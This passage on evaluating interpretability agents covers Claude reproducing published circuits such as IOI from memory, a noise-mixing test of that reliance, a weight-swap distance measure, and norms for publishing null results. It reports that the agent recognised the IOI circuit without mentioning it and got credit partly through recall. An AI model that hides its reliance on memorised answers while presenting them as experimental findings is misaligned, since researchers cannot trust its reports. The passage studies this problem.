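Memory is also a problem when researchers judge an agent by whether it reproduces published circuits. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six published circuits, including the IOI circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m and the entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B. The agent designed its own experiments and described what each component did. GPT-5 then matched these descriptions to the published ones.

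The agent appeared competitive with human researchers. But when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the types of attention head with their layer and head numbers, including the three name movers. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorized the circuit. For entity tracking, Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one.

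This was easy to miss. During the experiments, Claude didn't mention that it recognised the IOI task, mostly avoided the paper's terms and still got some heads wrong. To find out how far it relied on memory, the researchers replaced the real measurements with a mixture:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

An agent that ignored its experiments would do equally well at any α. Accuracy changed little until α passed 0.7 and then dropped sharply, so the agent was using the evidence to some extent. Below 0.7, the test can't distinguish memory from an ability to detect the pattern despite the noise.

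The published answers can also be wrong. Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160m a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The evaluation would have marked an agent wrong for rejecting the label. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and couldn't run further experiments scored about as well as the full agent. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent investigates.

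As a partial solution, they propose a measure that doesn't use published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the weights that control where the heads attend (KQ) and, separately, those that control what the heads write (OV):

distance = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the swap changes the model's predictions. A good grouping puts heads with small distances between them together. In GPT-2 small, groupings that scored well on this measure tended to match the published IOI groups, with a rank correlation of 0.74, but in Pythia-160m the correlation was 0.03. The measure could work badly in Pythia-160m, or the published Pythia groups could be unreliable. The measure also only compares heads within one model, so it can't show that a head in Pythia does the same job as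 one in GPT-2.

An agent that ports the IOI circuit to a new model can't recall the right head numbers, which gives some protection. But it will remember which head types it is supposed to find, and it may see them in weak evidence. A team could test for this by giving the agent a copy of the target model with random weights. If the agent still reports name movers, it is not a reliable judge of the real model. Asking the agent for its prediction before it runs anything, as Haklay and colleagues did, would also help.

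Agents are probably more useful at present for rerunning code and finding missing files than for deciding whether a mechanism has carried over to another model. Bai and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people judge interpretation and scope.

### Objections to publishing more null results

Reviewers may find a null result harder to judge than a positive one, because they have to consider every way the test could have gone wrong. Reporting the validity checks for failed ports makes this easier, and working code lets reviewers repeat the checks. Bai and colleagues found that evaluations were much less reliable without code, but they didn't compare null results with positive ones. Each evaluation also took more than two hours, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer. It seems reasonable to expect this much checking only for failures that would change how people use a finding.

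A second worry is that weak null results could flood the record. The existing venues are small. The ACL Anthology lists between 15 and 26 papers a year from 2020 to 2025 for the *Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP*, and *The Sixth Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* (2025) has 16. These counts include only accepted papers, so they don't show how many weak submissions the reviewers rejected. Open platforms would have no such review, and AI agents can now produce failed ports far faster than people can check them. Lan and colleagues suggest letting readers hide posts with many negative votes, or show only contributions from verified experts. Nobody has tested these filters on null results, and voting could hide a correct but unpopular result.

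A minimum standard would probably work better than votes. A report without a positive control could stay on the platform, labelled as unvalidated and not counted as evidence that the mechanism is absent. Other researchers could still use it to avoid repeating the same mistake, or run the missing control themselves.

Authors also gain little credit for this work. The MLRC organisers say that reproducibility studies do badly when judged on novelty, the field's usual standard. They have tried to increase the reward by moving publication to TMLR in 2023, holding a dedicated conference in 2025 and now obtaining the NeurIPS track. Lan and colleagues also propose public profiles that show a researcher's reviews, replications and negative results, much like the GitHub profiles programmers use when they apply for jobs.

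There is no good evidence yet that any of this changes what researchers publish. The emails that Franco and colleagues collected suggest that a venue that accepts null results could help researchers who expect theirs to be rejected. But it can't do much for those who have moved on to other projects unless the report is also quick to write.

### What a short negative report should contain

Two pages are enough to report most failed ports. The title should name the claim and the target model, so that a search for either will find the report. The entries in this table are invented and describe a search for name movers in a new model family.

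| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Models attempted | Exact checkpoints with 1 and 3 billion parameters. A smaller model failed the task, so its run is invalid |
| Code | An archived copy with the prompts, random seeds and software versions |
| Checks passed | Both models chose the right name in at least 96% of sentences. The same code found the known name movers in GPT-2 small |
| Scores | No head copied more than 12% of names. The best candidate circuit had a faithfulness of 0.31, and 20 random sets had 0.05 to 0.35 |
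| Original authors' response | They suggested testing longer sentences. The team did so, and the result didn't change |

The list of models has to include those where the port succeeded or the team gave up, because the published success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If the team had a preregistered plan or a registered report, a link to it lets readers check that the list is complete.

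Sharing code can take more work than writing the report, but without the code outsiders can do little with a disputed null result, as the argument over gaze heads in Bunny showed. In Lan and colleagues' example audit, the auditors define the behaviour they are testing, then record the checkpoint, tokenizer, random seeds, hardware, code version and exact test data. MLRC recommends depositing the code in the Software Heritage Archive, which gives it a permanent identifier.

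A report should list each check with its result, so that readers can see which one an invalid run failed. Quirke's report of the Llama run omitted this list. Reports should also give the scores alongside their random controls and, where possible, the source model's score from the same code.

Before publishing, the team should send the report to the original authors and give them a fixed time to reply, perhaps three weeks. They may recognise a bug or know of a setting that the paper left out. Lan and colleagues describe a similar public discussion about sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's activations into simpler features. Researchers defended their claims, cleared up misunderstandings and shared further results. The original authors shouldn't be able to block publication, though. If they don't answer in time, the team can note in the report when it wrote to them and add any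 reply later.
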